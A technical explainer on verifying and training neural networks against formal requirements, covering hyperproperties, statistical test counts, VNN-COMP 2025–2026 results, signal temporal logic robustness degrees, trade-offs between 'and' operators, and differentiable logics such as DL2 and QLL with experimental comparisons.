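A single decision, by contrast, cannot violate the loan rule. Rejecting an applicant with an income of £40,000 becomes a violation when the network also approves an otherwise identical applicant with £35,000. Seshia and colleagues call such requirements hyperproperties, a term from computer security for properties of sets of traces. Showing a violation of global perturbation robustness, semantic invariance, monotonicity or individual fairness takes two runs. For local perturbation robustness, one run is enough because x is fixed and f(x) is known in advance.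 No finite number of runs can show with certainty whether group fairness holds unless they cover the whole population.

A requirement on pairs of runs can be verified as a requirement on single runs of a larger network. An engineer puts two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one network with inputs x₁ and x₂. R is then an ordinary precondition and S an ordinary postcondition. However, doubling the network can make verification take much longer. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that verification is NP-hard even for simple input–output constraints, so the worst-case time of all known methods grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

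The number of runs also depends on what counts as a run. Consider a consistency rule for the brake's video, where det(t) means that the network detects a certain object in frame t:

for every frame t: det(t − 1) ∧ det(t + 1) ⇒ det(t)

At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian who is there in one frame and again two frames later was almost certainly there in between. A detector that reports the pedestrian in both of those frames can therefore be required to report them in the middle one. A single run can expose a violation if a run is a whole drive, but it takes three runs if each one processes a single image. The rule is useful because engineers can check it on recorded video without labels, although they need some way to tell that the detections belong to the same object. It can raise a false alarm when a lamp post briefly hides the pedestrian, and a network that never detects anything satisfies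 it.

Until 2026, VNN-LIB, the standard language for neural network properties, had no direct way to state a requirement on two runs, because its first version assumed one network with one input and one output. Users worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one file before verification. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects that the merged file is not the one that runs in the product, and that a verifier cannot reuse its computations about one copy for the other. The new version lets users declare several networks, or the same network several times.

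### From "for all inputs" to "with probability at least p"

A single counterexample refutes a requirement on all inputs, however rare that input is. If rare failures are tolerable, engineers can require a probability instead. Probabilistic perturbation robustness draws the change δ at random:

P[ f(x + δ) = f(x) ] ≥ p

This suits sensor noise but is weak against an attacker, who deliberately looks for the exceptions, however improbable they are. Average-case perturbation robustness lies between the two. It takes the worst permitted change for each image and averages the resulting loss over a distribution of images.

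Temporal logic has a similar extension. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, give the example of keeping a safe distance for the next ten seconds with a probability of at least 0.99:

P≥0.99 [ G[0,10] ( d(t) ≥ d_min ) ]

Their tool fits a noise model to past sensor errors, draws many possible versions of the true signal, and counts how many satisfy the formula. The resulting probability is accurate only if the noise model is accurate.

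How many tests does such a claim need? Suppose engineers want to show that a detector fails on fewer than 0.1 per cent of inputs. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the probability of n independent tests without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence this must be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

So 2,995 tests without a failure are enough. To allow for one failure, the engineers must plan about 4,740 tests from the start. For a failure rate of one in a million, they need about three million tests without a failure.

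Estimating an unknown rate takes far more data than ruling out a high one. To estimate a probability to within ε of its true value with confidence 1 − δ, Quansah and Bonnah use a general bound on the number of samples, N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). With ε = 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, this requires about 1.84 million samples. The bound is high because it holds for every true probability, including one half, where random variation is greatest.

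Three things limit what the 2,995 tests show. The tests must be independent, but a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 2,995 images in 100 seconds, nearly all of the same scene. They must also come from the distribution in which the car will drive, so tests in daylight don't support claims about driving at night. Finally, the failure rate is per image. At 30 images a second, a rate of 0.1 per cent means one missed image every 33 seconds on average.

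Randomised smoothing uses samples to obtain a statement about all small changes to an image. It replaces the network with a vote in which the network classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and the most frequent label wins. If the network gives a noisy copy the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) in straight-line distance can alter the result of the vote, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this bound is about 0.58. The bound applies to the vote, not to the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from samples.

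Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. For a target of 90 per cent, engineers might take 99 labelled images and compute for each how badly the correct label fits the network's output. They use the 90th smallest of these values as a limit, and for a new image they return every label that fits at least that well. The guarantee holds for any network, provided the new image comes from the same source as the 99. But the probability is an average over all images, so it can still be 90 per cent when 5 per cent of the images show cyclists and the sets miss every cyclist.

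### What current verifiers can prove

Huang and colleagues distinguish Boolean, approximate and statistical guarantees. For a Boolean guarantee, a tool either confirms the property or returns a counterexample. An approximate guarantee bounds the answer from one or both sides, and a statistical guarantee comes with an error tolerance. The annual verification competition mainly tests for Boolean guarantees. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main track had 16 benchmarks that year and the organisers ranked seven tools. A year later, the track had 24 benchmarks and 13 tools. The tool α,β-CROWN won both years. It computes bounds on the outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose.

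The winner of the 2026 competition solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A new tool, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the competition recorded no wrong answers from it.

At least eight of the 24 benchmarks test only robustness to perturbations of given images. Others test input–output conditions, such as those for ACAS Xu and for networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid. Some place requirements on controllers, for example that a system in a safe state stays in one. A few test monotonicity, and none of those that Ladner and colleagues describe tests fairness.

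The smaller second track included two benchmarks based on ACAS Xu that compare several runs or networks. One has 50 monotonicity problems, and four tools found counterexamples for all of them. The organisers had not yet received a description of this benchmark, so it is unclear whether anyone expected the networks to be monotonic. In the other, which relates networks of matching structure, the winning tool proved 46 of 50 properties and refuted the other four.

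Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the network's size. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, including properties that allow changes to every pixel. On a benchmark of much smaller networks, chosen to be difficult, it solved only 38 of 60 problems. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for traffic sign recognition, and the winner found counterexamples for 36 of them.

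The benchmark closest to the emergency brake uses a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector. Its property requires that, for every permitted change to the image, at least one predicted box still finds the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved 66 of 72 cases. Each 52 × 52 pixel image contains 8,112 colour values, compared with 1.8 million for the brake's camera.

A verdict of "proved" can also be wrong. The competition's organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, but they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have scored as well as ACT.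 ACT's answers there may be right, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. The winner gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof for inputs very close to a class boundary, because many verifiers use exact real numbers while the network runs with limited precision. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users specify which kind of number they mean. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require every tool to supply a proof that another program can check.

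## How can a logical formula return a degree of satisfaction?

Anyone can compute the margin by hand for a rule with one distance and one limit, but most requirements combine several conditions with words such as "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". STL's satisfaction degree, which most of the literature calls "robustness", combines the margins of these conditions into a single number.

### One syntax, two semantics

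Maler and Ničković describe STL as an extension of metric temporal logic, an older logic for the timing of true-or-false events. STL adds numerical predicates, which compare a function h of the signal x with zero. For example, "the distance exceeds 5 metres" becomes dist − 5 > 0. Every formula φ has one of these forms:

φ ::= true | h(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The interval [a,b] is measured from the current moment. The other operators are abbreviations. "Or" (∨) is defined using "not" and "and", F[a,b] φ ("eventually") means true U[a,b] φ, and G[a,b] φ ("always") means ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. "If P then Q" means "not P, or Q".

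| Formula | Boolean semantics: true at time t if | Satisfaction degree at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t | minus the degree of φ |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both are true at t | minimum of the two degrees |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one is true at t | maximum of the two degrees |
| G[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b | minimum of φ's degree over those times |
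| F[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time from t + a to t + b | maximum of φ's degree over those times |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some time t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ₁ is true until then | maximum over t′ of the smaller of φ₂'s degree at t′ and φ₁'s lowest degree until t′ |

The rules also work for nested operators. Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal whose absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In STL this is F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1). To compute the degree of satisfaction, a program finds the lowest value of 1 − |x| in each 300-unit window and takes the highest of these.

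Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, worked out the numerical semantics for metric temporal logic. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler extended it to STL in 2010. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, by Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, gives an algorithm that computes the degree of satisfaction in time that grows linearly with the size of the signal.

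### The braking rule as a number

Suppose the car with the emergency brake is moving throughout a short trip, so that the rule reduces to G (dist > 5). The measured distances are 12, 9, 6.5, 5.5 and 7 metres. Subtracting 5 gives 7, 4, 1.5, 0.5 and 2, and the minimum, +0.5, is the degree of satisfaction. If the fourth distance is 4.5 metres instead of 5.5, the degree is −0.5 and the Boolean verdict changes from true to false.

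Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a recorded trace has a nonzero degree of satisfaction ε, every trace that stays less than |ε| away from it at all times has the same verdict. With a degree of +0.5, every distance reading could therefore be wrong by almost half a metre without changing the verdict.

The same reasoning can cover the gaps between readings. If the distance never changes faster than 10 metres per second and the sensor takes 30 readings a second, the distance changes by at most 0.33 metres between readings, so a degree of +0.5 rules out a violation between them. At two readings a second, the same degree does not rule one out, because the distance could change by up to 5 metres between readings.

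The computed number can be smaller than the true margin. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that is constantly 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by 2 before violating the rule. But its margin within each range is 1, and "or" takes the larger of the two margins, so the computed number is 1. The number is exact for a trace that satisfies a formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always", such as G (dist > 5).

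A degree of zero decides nothing, since it is the same whether the predicate is dist > 5 or dist ≥ 5. This matters for the full braking rule, "if the car is moving, the distance exceeds 5 metres". If "moving" means speed > 0, the degree at each moment is

max( −speed, dist − 5 )

When the car has stopped 2 metres from a pedestrian, the formula's value is max(0, −3) = 0. The trip satisfies the rule, but its degree is zero. Engineers can avoid this zero by counting the car as moving only above, say, 0.5 km/h.

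A falsifier can also use the number to guide its search for a counterexample. Suppose a car starts 30 metres from a pedestrian, reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The falsifier can vary only the initial speed.

| Initial speed | Closest distance | Boolean verdict | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 18.75 m | true | +13.75 |
| 14 m/s | 10.75 m | true | +5.75 |
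| 16 m/s | 6 m | true | +1 |
| 17 m/s | 3.4 m | false | −1.6 |

The first three verdicts are all "true", but the degrees fall from 13.75 to 1, so the falsifier should try higher speeds.

This guidance is weaker when the failure lies in the learned component. Suppose the falsifier varies the colour of the pedestrian's coat instead. As long as the network detects the pedestrian in time, the car stops at the same place and the degree doesn't change. At the first colour that makes the network miss the pedestrian, the degree may suddenly fall to −5. The search therefore has no slope to follow towards the failure, just as with a Boolean verdict.

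### What the minimum leaves out

Distances of 40, 40, 40, 5.5 and 40 metres also give a degree of +0.5. Most people would prefer this trip to the one that stayed within 12 metres of the obstacle throughout, but the minimum depends only on the worst moment, not on how many close approaches there were.

Units are a more serious problem. Suppose the car must stay more than 5 metres away and drive below 50 km/h, and at some moment it is 5.5 metres away and driving at 49 km/h. The margins are 0.5 metres and 1 km/h, so the minimum is 0.5, from the distance. If speed is measured in metres per second instead, its margin is 0.28, which becomes the minimum. The sign stays the same, but the size of the number depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

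Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, show the effect on data from real robots. A robot arm had to push a bowl across a table, preferably without touching the table. They specified that whenever the arm makes contact with something, the height of its hand must exceed 0.25:

G [ contact > 100 ⇒ z > 0.25 ]

The contact sensor reads about 20 without contact and more than 500 with it. Runs without contact therefore scored about 100 − 20 = 80, while runs with contact scored about 0, because heights vary by only fractions of a unit. The highest scores went to runs in which the arm never touched the bowl it was supposed to push, so an average of these scores would mostly measure how often the arm failed to touch the bowl.

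The usual remedy is to divide each signal by its normal operating range, so that all margins become numbers without units. The score then depends on the choice of ranges.

### Why no "and" has every good property

If "not" flips the sign of a degree, defining "and" also defines the other operators. "P or Q" means "not (not P and not Q)", and "always" is an "and" over all moments. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) therefore asked which properties "and" should have for a robot to learn from the resulting degree, and which of those properties are compatible. Below, A(x, y) is the degree of an "and" whose two parts have degrees x and y.

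**Soundness** means that a positive score always corresponds to a true formula and a negative score to a false one. Without it, an optimiser could find a plan that has a positive score even though the car comes too close to a pedestrian.

**Idempotence** means that A(x, x) = x. Without it, writing the same requirement twice changes the degree of satisfaction. For example, one common smooth substitute for the minimum gives −0.19 for two copies of a requirement with degree +0.5, which wrongly indicates that the requirement is violated.

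**Smoothness** means that A has no jumps and its slopes change continuously. The minimum has a kink wherever two parts tie for lowest, because the slope switches from one part to the other. Methods that follow the slope can jump back and forth across the kink without making progress.

These three properties are incompatible, and the proof needs only the behaviour of A near zero. Suppose that A has all three.

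1. Fix any y > 0 and vary x. By soundness, A(x, y) is negative when x < 0 and not negative when x > 0. Since A has no jumps, A(0, y) = 0.
2. This holds for every positive y, so A stays at 0 as y grows from 0. Its slope in the y direction at the point (0, 0) is therefore 0. With x and y exchanged, the same argument shows that the slope in the x direction is also 0.
3. A smooth function with both slopes equal to 0 is flat at that point, so for small ε the value A(ε, ε) is much smaller than ε. But idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, a contradiction.

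Any two of the properties are compatible. The minimum is sound and idempotent, and the average is idempotent and smooth. The function (x² + y²)(x + y − √(x² + y²)), which is positive exactly when x and y are both positive, is sound and smooth.

**Shadow-lifting** means that if all parts have the same degree, other than zero, improving any one of them raises the total. The minimum lacks this property. If a robot violates two requirements by 2 each and learns to reduce one violation to 1, the minimum is still −2. Because the improvement doesn't raise its score, the robot may abandon it.

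**Associativity** means that "(P and Q) and R" has the same degree as "P and (Q and R)". Without it, two engineers who bracket the same requirement differently can get different scores. Averaging in pairs, for example, gives R half the weight in the first formula and P half the weight in the second.

An idempotent, shadow-lifting "and" cannot be associative. Suppose it were, and compare two sets of three degrees for a small ε > 0:

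- 1, 1, 1 + ε: grouping the two equal values gives A(A(1, 1), 1 + ε) = A(1, 1 + ε)
- 1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε: grouping the two equal values gives A(1, A(1 + ε, 1 + ε)) = A(1, 1 + ε)

Both sets get the same score. But shadow-lifting requires the score to rise, because the middle part has improved from 1 to 1 + ε while the others have stayed the same. This step assumes that A is smooth where all parts are equal, so that small gains add up. Varnai and Dimarogonas dropped associativity and defined a separate operator for each number of parts.

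### What the alternatives give up

Researchers looked for substitutes for the minimum mainly because it is hard to optimise. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) explain in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* that the exact method, mixed-integer programming, needs a new integer variable for every predicate at every time step. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

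The **smoothed minimum** replaces the minimum of m numbers with

−(1/k) ln( e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ) )

where k controls the sharpness. The result is never above the true minimum and, as *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) notes, the error is at most ln(m)/k. For the five distances in the first braking trip, k = 1 gives 0.016 and k = 10 gives almost exactly 0.5. The error grows with the length of the trip. A car that keeps a constant margin of 0.5 metres for 18,000 readings, ten minutes at 30 a second, scores −0.48 with k = 10. A larger k reduces the error but brings back slopes that change almost as abruptly as those of the minimum.

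The corresponding formula for the maximum overestimates it, so a plan can score above zero on an "eventually" requirement that it never meets. Gilpin and colleagues instead use a weighted average, which is never above the true maximum. A positive score then guarantees satisfaction, provided that the logical formula has "not" only directly in front of predicates. They call this property soundness. A negative score is inconclusive. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) treats the two guarantees separately and calls a measure "reverse-sound" if a negative score guarantees a violation.

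The **arithmetic-geometric mean** takes every moment into account. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first scale all signals to lie between −1 and 1. If all m parts are positive, the degree of an "and" is

( (1 + a₁) · … · (1 + aₘ) )^(1/m) − 1

and otherwise it is the sum of the negative parts divided by m. Scaled by 50 metres, the trip with distances 12, 9, 6.5, 5.5 and 7 scores 0.03 and the trip with 40, 40, 40, 5.5 and 40 scores 0.27, so this measure distinguishes the two trips that the minimum could not.

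But the score jumps at the boundary. If the one close approach in the second trip shrinks from just above 5 metres to exactly 5, the score drops from 0.27 to 0. Averaging can also give one severe failure a better score than many slight ones. In a trip of 1,000 readings, a single reading of 0 metres, which is a collision, gives −0.00005, while a hundred readings of 4.9 metres give a worse score of −0.0001.

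**Varnai and Dimarogonas's own operator** is a weighted average in which the lowest part has the greatest weight. If all parts are positive, part i has the weight

wᵢ = e^( −ν (aᵢ − a_min) / a_min )

where a larger ν brings the result closer to the minimum. For violations, a similar formula first squeezes all parts into negative values, which keeps the result sound. The operator has kinks only where parts tie for lowest. However, improving one part can lower the total. With ν = 3 and one part at −1, raising the other part from −1 to −0.5 lifts the total from −1 to −0.93, but raising it further to 0 lowers the total to −0.97. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that this happens with every "and" that has all the properties they wanted, which also include giving proportional results when all degrees are multiplied by the same number.

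| "And" operator | Sound | Idempotent | Associative | Smooth | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Smoothed minimum | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | yes | no | except at ties for lowest | yes |

**Time-based degrees** measure how far events could shift in time without changing the verdict. If a car must stop within 3 seconds and stops after 2.6, the degree is 0.4 seconds. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) traces the idea to Donzé and Maler and proves that two versions are sound, one in which all the conditions in a formula shift together and one in which each may shift by a different amount. These degrees do not show how close the car came to the pedestrian. They also jump when a condition switches between true and false.

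Varnai and Dimarogonas compared the operators in small simulated trials, in which a robot had to keep visiting two nearby regions, with 25 learning runs for each setting. When a controller weakly guided the robot towards a good solution, every run with the minimum or their own operator found a feasible solution, compared with 28 per cent of runs with the arithmetic-geometric mean. The task was satisfied 20 to 25 per cent sooner with their operator than with the minimum. Without any guidance, 84 per cent of runs found a feasible solution with the minimum, 60 per cent with their operator and 48 per cent with the arithmetic-geometric mean.

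In *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021), Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues had a simulated robot arm try to visit three regions within set times. With Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the score to choose the next attempt, 29.9 per cent of attempts succeeded under Gilpin and colleagues' measure, 27.4 per cent under Varnai and Dimarogonas's and 12.7 per cent under the minimum. With an evolutionary search method, the best measure reached 6.7 per cent and the minimum 1.7 per cent, which is four successes against one, as each experiment had about 60 attempts. The trials suggest that the minimum can slow learning, but they are too small to establish which replacement is best.

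Dhonthi and colleagues also list each operator's properties, but two entries conflict with the formulas. They list the arithmetic-geometric mean as free of jumps, but it jumps at the boundary. They also list the smoothed minimum as not shadow-lifting, although when its m parts are equal, improving one raises the total by 1/m of the improvement.

### Extensions from 2026

STL can require a signal to settle near a value written into the formula, but not near a value left unspecified. Signal first-order logic can express this second requirement because its formulas may contain "there is a value r such that …". *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) defines a satisfaction degree for this logic, in which "there is" becomes a maximum over all candidate values and "for all" becomes a minimum.

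In their example, a signal f must settle within 10 time units after an event at time t and then stay within 0.5 of some value r for 8 units:

∃r ∃c ∈ [0,10] ∀d ∈ [0,8]: |f(t + c + d) − r| ≤ 0.5

After one event the signal settles perfectly, so the degree is 0.5, the highest possible. After another it keeps swinging, and in the calmest 8-unit window it ranges from 1.75 to 3. The best r is the midpoint, 2.375, from which the signal deviates by at most 0.625, so the degree is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. A program monitoring the signal live can compute the degree only 18 units after the event, once it has all the readings.

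Chalupa and colleagues tested such a monitor on simulated flights. For drones avoiding each other, it needed at most 0.021 seconds per new piece of signal, and a new piece arrived every 0.1 seconds. For an F-16 that had to regain altitude and hold it, the monitor took 0.21 seconds per piece, and a new piece arrived every 0.033 seconds. They consider this fast enough for warnings, though not for control. But at the F-16 rate, the monitor would need 210 seconds to process 33 seconds of flight, so its warnings would come later and later.

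The satisfaction degree describes a trace that already exists. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) instead ask how strong a disturbance a system can withstand. They define resilience as the largest ε for which the system satisfies the formula under every disturbance of size up to ε, and compute a lower bound on it from a mathematical model of the system.

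Two trips with the same degree of satisfaction can differ widely in how much disturbance they tolerate. Suppose both have a degree of +0.5 metres, but the first comes closest to the obstacle after 2 seconds and the second after 10. If an uncorrected disturbance makes the car approach faster than planned, the first trip can tolerate just under 0.25 metres per second of extra speed, and the second just under 0.05.

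## What happens when a formula becomes a training loss?

The satisfaction degree measures how a finished system behaves. A similar number can be used earlier, to train a network to satisfy a formula. Training relies on gradients, so researchers first translate the formula, including its "and", "or" and "not", into a differentiable function. They call such a translation a differentiable logic.

Training on labelled data alone often doesn't produce the required property. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained small networks that labelled 97.6 per cent of handwritten-digit test images correctly. When every pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a verifier found a counterexample near every image it checked.

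### One training step

Property-driven training adds a second term to the usual objective. The aim is to find weights w that minimise the average, over the labelled images (x, y), of

ℓ(w, (x, y)) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ β of ℓ_φ(w, (x + δ, y))

Here ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss and ℓ_φ is the logical loss, the number that the differentiable logic assigns to the formula φ. The largest permitted change to the image is β, and λ now sets the weight of the logical loss. For each batch of images, the training program:

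1. computes the prediction loss on the original images
2. searches near each image for the change δ that makes the logical loss largest
3. multiplies the logical loss at that point by λ and adds it to the prediction loss
4. moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the sum

The search in step 2 usually uses projected gradient descent. The program shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the logical loss, moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range, and repeats this 20 or 30 times. The search can miss the worst input, so the loss it finds may be lower than the true maximum.

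Choosing λ is difficult. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, tried 15 values between 0 and 10 for each combination of dataset, property and logic. A poor choice could make a logic expected to do badly outperform one expected to do well, and short trial runs did not reliably predict the best value for long ones. The 2026 experiments instead adjust λ automatically so that the logical loss influences the weights half as strongly as the prediction loss.

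The extra term can also reduce accuracy. One property in the 2023 comparison required the network to give each group of similar traffic signs, such as speed limits, either almost all of the probability or almost none. With a logic called DL2, the share of images that met this requirement rose from 50.0 to 77.3 per cent, while the share of correct labels fell from 89.9 to 88.2 per cent.

### Four ways to translate "and"

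DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), from 2019, was designed for neural networks. Fuzzy logics are much older and give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The STL-based logic uses Varnai and Dimarogonas's weighted average, with the sign reversed so that lower values mean truer statements. Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), from 2026, has a hardness setting, p. Its "and" is the smoothed minimum from the previous section with the sign reversed, and p corresponds to k.

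| Logic | What counts as true | "a and b" | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | exactly 0; violations are positive | a + b | slope 1 for every violated part, 0 for every satisfied one |
| Gödel (fuzzy) | 1 | min(a, b) | only the lower part receives any |
| Łukasiewicz (fuzzy) | 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | equal for both parts, but none if a + b is below 1 |
| Product (fuzzy) | 1 | a · b | the slope for each part is the value of the other |
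| STL-based | below 0 | weighted average | all parts can receive some, but the direction can differ strongly from that of the maximum |
| QLL | 0 or below | (1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | every part receives some, the most violated part the most |

A fourth fuzzy logic, Yager's, has a setting that moves its "and" from Łukasiewicz's version towards Gödel's.

Suppose one condition is violated by 0.5 and another is satisfied by a margin of 0.1. In DL2 their losses are 0.5 and 0, so only the first contributes to the gradient. In QLL their values are +0.5 and −0.1. The first condition receives 95 per cent of the gradient when p = 5 and 65 per cent when p = 1, and the second receives the rest.

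The small share for the satisfied condition helps the search for the worst input. If an image satisfies every condition by a margin, its DL2 loss is 0, and so is the loss of all its close neighbours. The search then has no slope to follow towards a violation. Fuzzy logics have the same problem, because a comparison scores 1 as soon as it holds. In QLL and the STL-based logic, the loss keeps falling below 0 as the margin grows, so the search can follow the slope towards a smaller margin.

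The logics also measure violations differently. For the requirement x ≤ y, DL2 uses the absolute excess, so 21 ≤ 20 is violated by 1 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 by 1,000. The fuzzy version in the 2023 comparison divides the excess by the size of the numbers, so both inequalities get a truth value of about 0.98.

Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compared the older logics using Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. None had all the properties they examined, because no "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. DL2, the product logic and the STL-based logic are shadow-lifting, while the other fuzzy logics are not.

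Varnai and Dimarogonas had sketched a proof that their operator is shadow-lifting, but only for the case where all parts are satisfied. In this work, Affeldt and colleagues proved the case where some parts are violated. They also found mistakes in their own earlier formulas for scaling fuzzy comparisons to lie between 0 and 1.

They conclude that DL2 and the product logic are the most promising for combining shadow-lifting with good algebraic properties and a sound proof system. But shadow-lifting requires only a positive slope, which can still be tiny. If ten conditions each have a truth value of 0.5, the product logic's slope for each is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.

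### When "satisfied" reads as "violated"

Like the smoothed minimum, QLL's "and" can have the wrong sign. Suppose two conditions both hold, each with a value of −0.1. The exact "and" is their maximum, −0.1, so the formula is true. With p = 5, the soft version gives

(1/5) ln(e^(−0.5) + e^(−0.5)) = −0.1 + (ln 2)/5 ≈ +0.04

which reads as violated. The soft "or" errs in the other direction. Two violated conditions at +0.1 each give 0.1 − (ln 2)/5 ≈ −0.04, which reads as satisfied. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, prove that this pattern is general, so the soft "and" is never too lenient and the soft "or" is never too strict. A negative value therefore guarantees that a formula built only from comparisons and "and" is true for that input. Once the formula also contains "or", the sign guarantees nothing. A larger p reduces these errors,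 just as a larger k does for the smoothed minimum.

For one of the properties in the experiments, the soft value is never negative. "Classification robustness" is local perturbation robustness measured against the correct label c, which must score at least as high as every label i. Flinkow and colleagues write this in QLL as an "and" over all labels, including c itself. With scores s, the loss at one input is

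(1/p) ln Σ e^(p(sᵢ − s_c))

The term for i = c is e⁰ = 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and the loss is positive no matter how far the correct label's score exceeds the others.

With p = 1, this formula is cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. Applying cross-entropy to the worst nearby image is an established method called adversarial training. The experiments on this property use p = 5, which makes the loss cross-entropy with all scores multiplied by five and the result divided by five. These experiments use a network without adversarial training as the baseline, so they do not show whether QLL does better on this property than adversarial training.

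### Surviving an attack and passing verification

Flinkow and colleagues tested the logics on three sets of 28 × 28 pixel images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes, shoes and bags), and 340 photographs of dice. They trained each network five times with different random seeds and did not tune the settings for each logic.

They then checked the networks in two ways. An attack uses the same kind of search as training to look for a violation near each test image, and an image passes if the attack finds none. A verifier called Marabou tries to prove that no violation exists near the image, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. Because verification is slow, they ran it on a random subset of the test images.

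The table shows results for MNIST. "Strong classification robustness" requires the correct label's score to stay above 0.7 when each pixel changes by up to 0.1. Despite its name, it allows another label to score higher. For classification robustness, each pixel may change by up to 0.2. The figures are average percentages of images, and ± marks the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Property and logic | Survived attack with the logic's own loss | Survived attack with a QLL loss | Verified | Timed out |
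|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: DL2 | 100 | 62.7 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Strong: STL-based | 100 | 100 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Strong: QLL | 100 | 100 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Classification: DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 |
| Classification: four fuzzy logics | 92.3 to 94.7 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Classification: STL-based | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Classification: QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 |

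On strong classification robustness, the network trained with DL2 resisted every attack that used the DL2 loss, yet the verifier proved the property for only 24.2 per cent of the images. Timeouts explain part of the difference, but the verifier found counterexamples for about 47 per cent of the images. The attacks probably missed these because the DL2 loss has no slope where the property is satisfied, so it gives no guidance to an attack that starts from a satisfied image. When the researchers attacked the same network with a QLL loss, it resisted only 62.7 per cent of the attacks.

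The effect is larger for the fuzzy logics. More than nine in ten images survived attacks that used the logics' own losses, but almost none survived the QLL attack. A developer who tests a network with the loss that trained it may therefore get a misleading result.

QLL and the STL-based logic have identical results on strong classification robustness because the property is a single comparison with no "and", and both logics translate comparisons the same way. These results therefore can't show which logic translates "and" better. They do suggest that letting the loss fall below 0 helps, since this is the main difference between these two logics and DL2 here.

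QLL has a clear lead on classification robustness, but the results vary widely between runs. The verifier also timed out on 30.0 per cent of the images, so QLL's true average on the verified subset could be anywhere between 46 and 76 per cent. DL2's results vary even more. Its average is 10.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 21.6 over five runs, so one run must have reached at least 46 per cent, as much as QLL's average, and the other four must have been close to zero.

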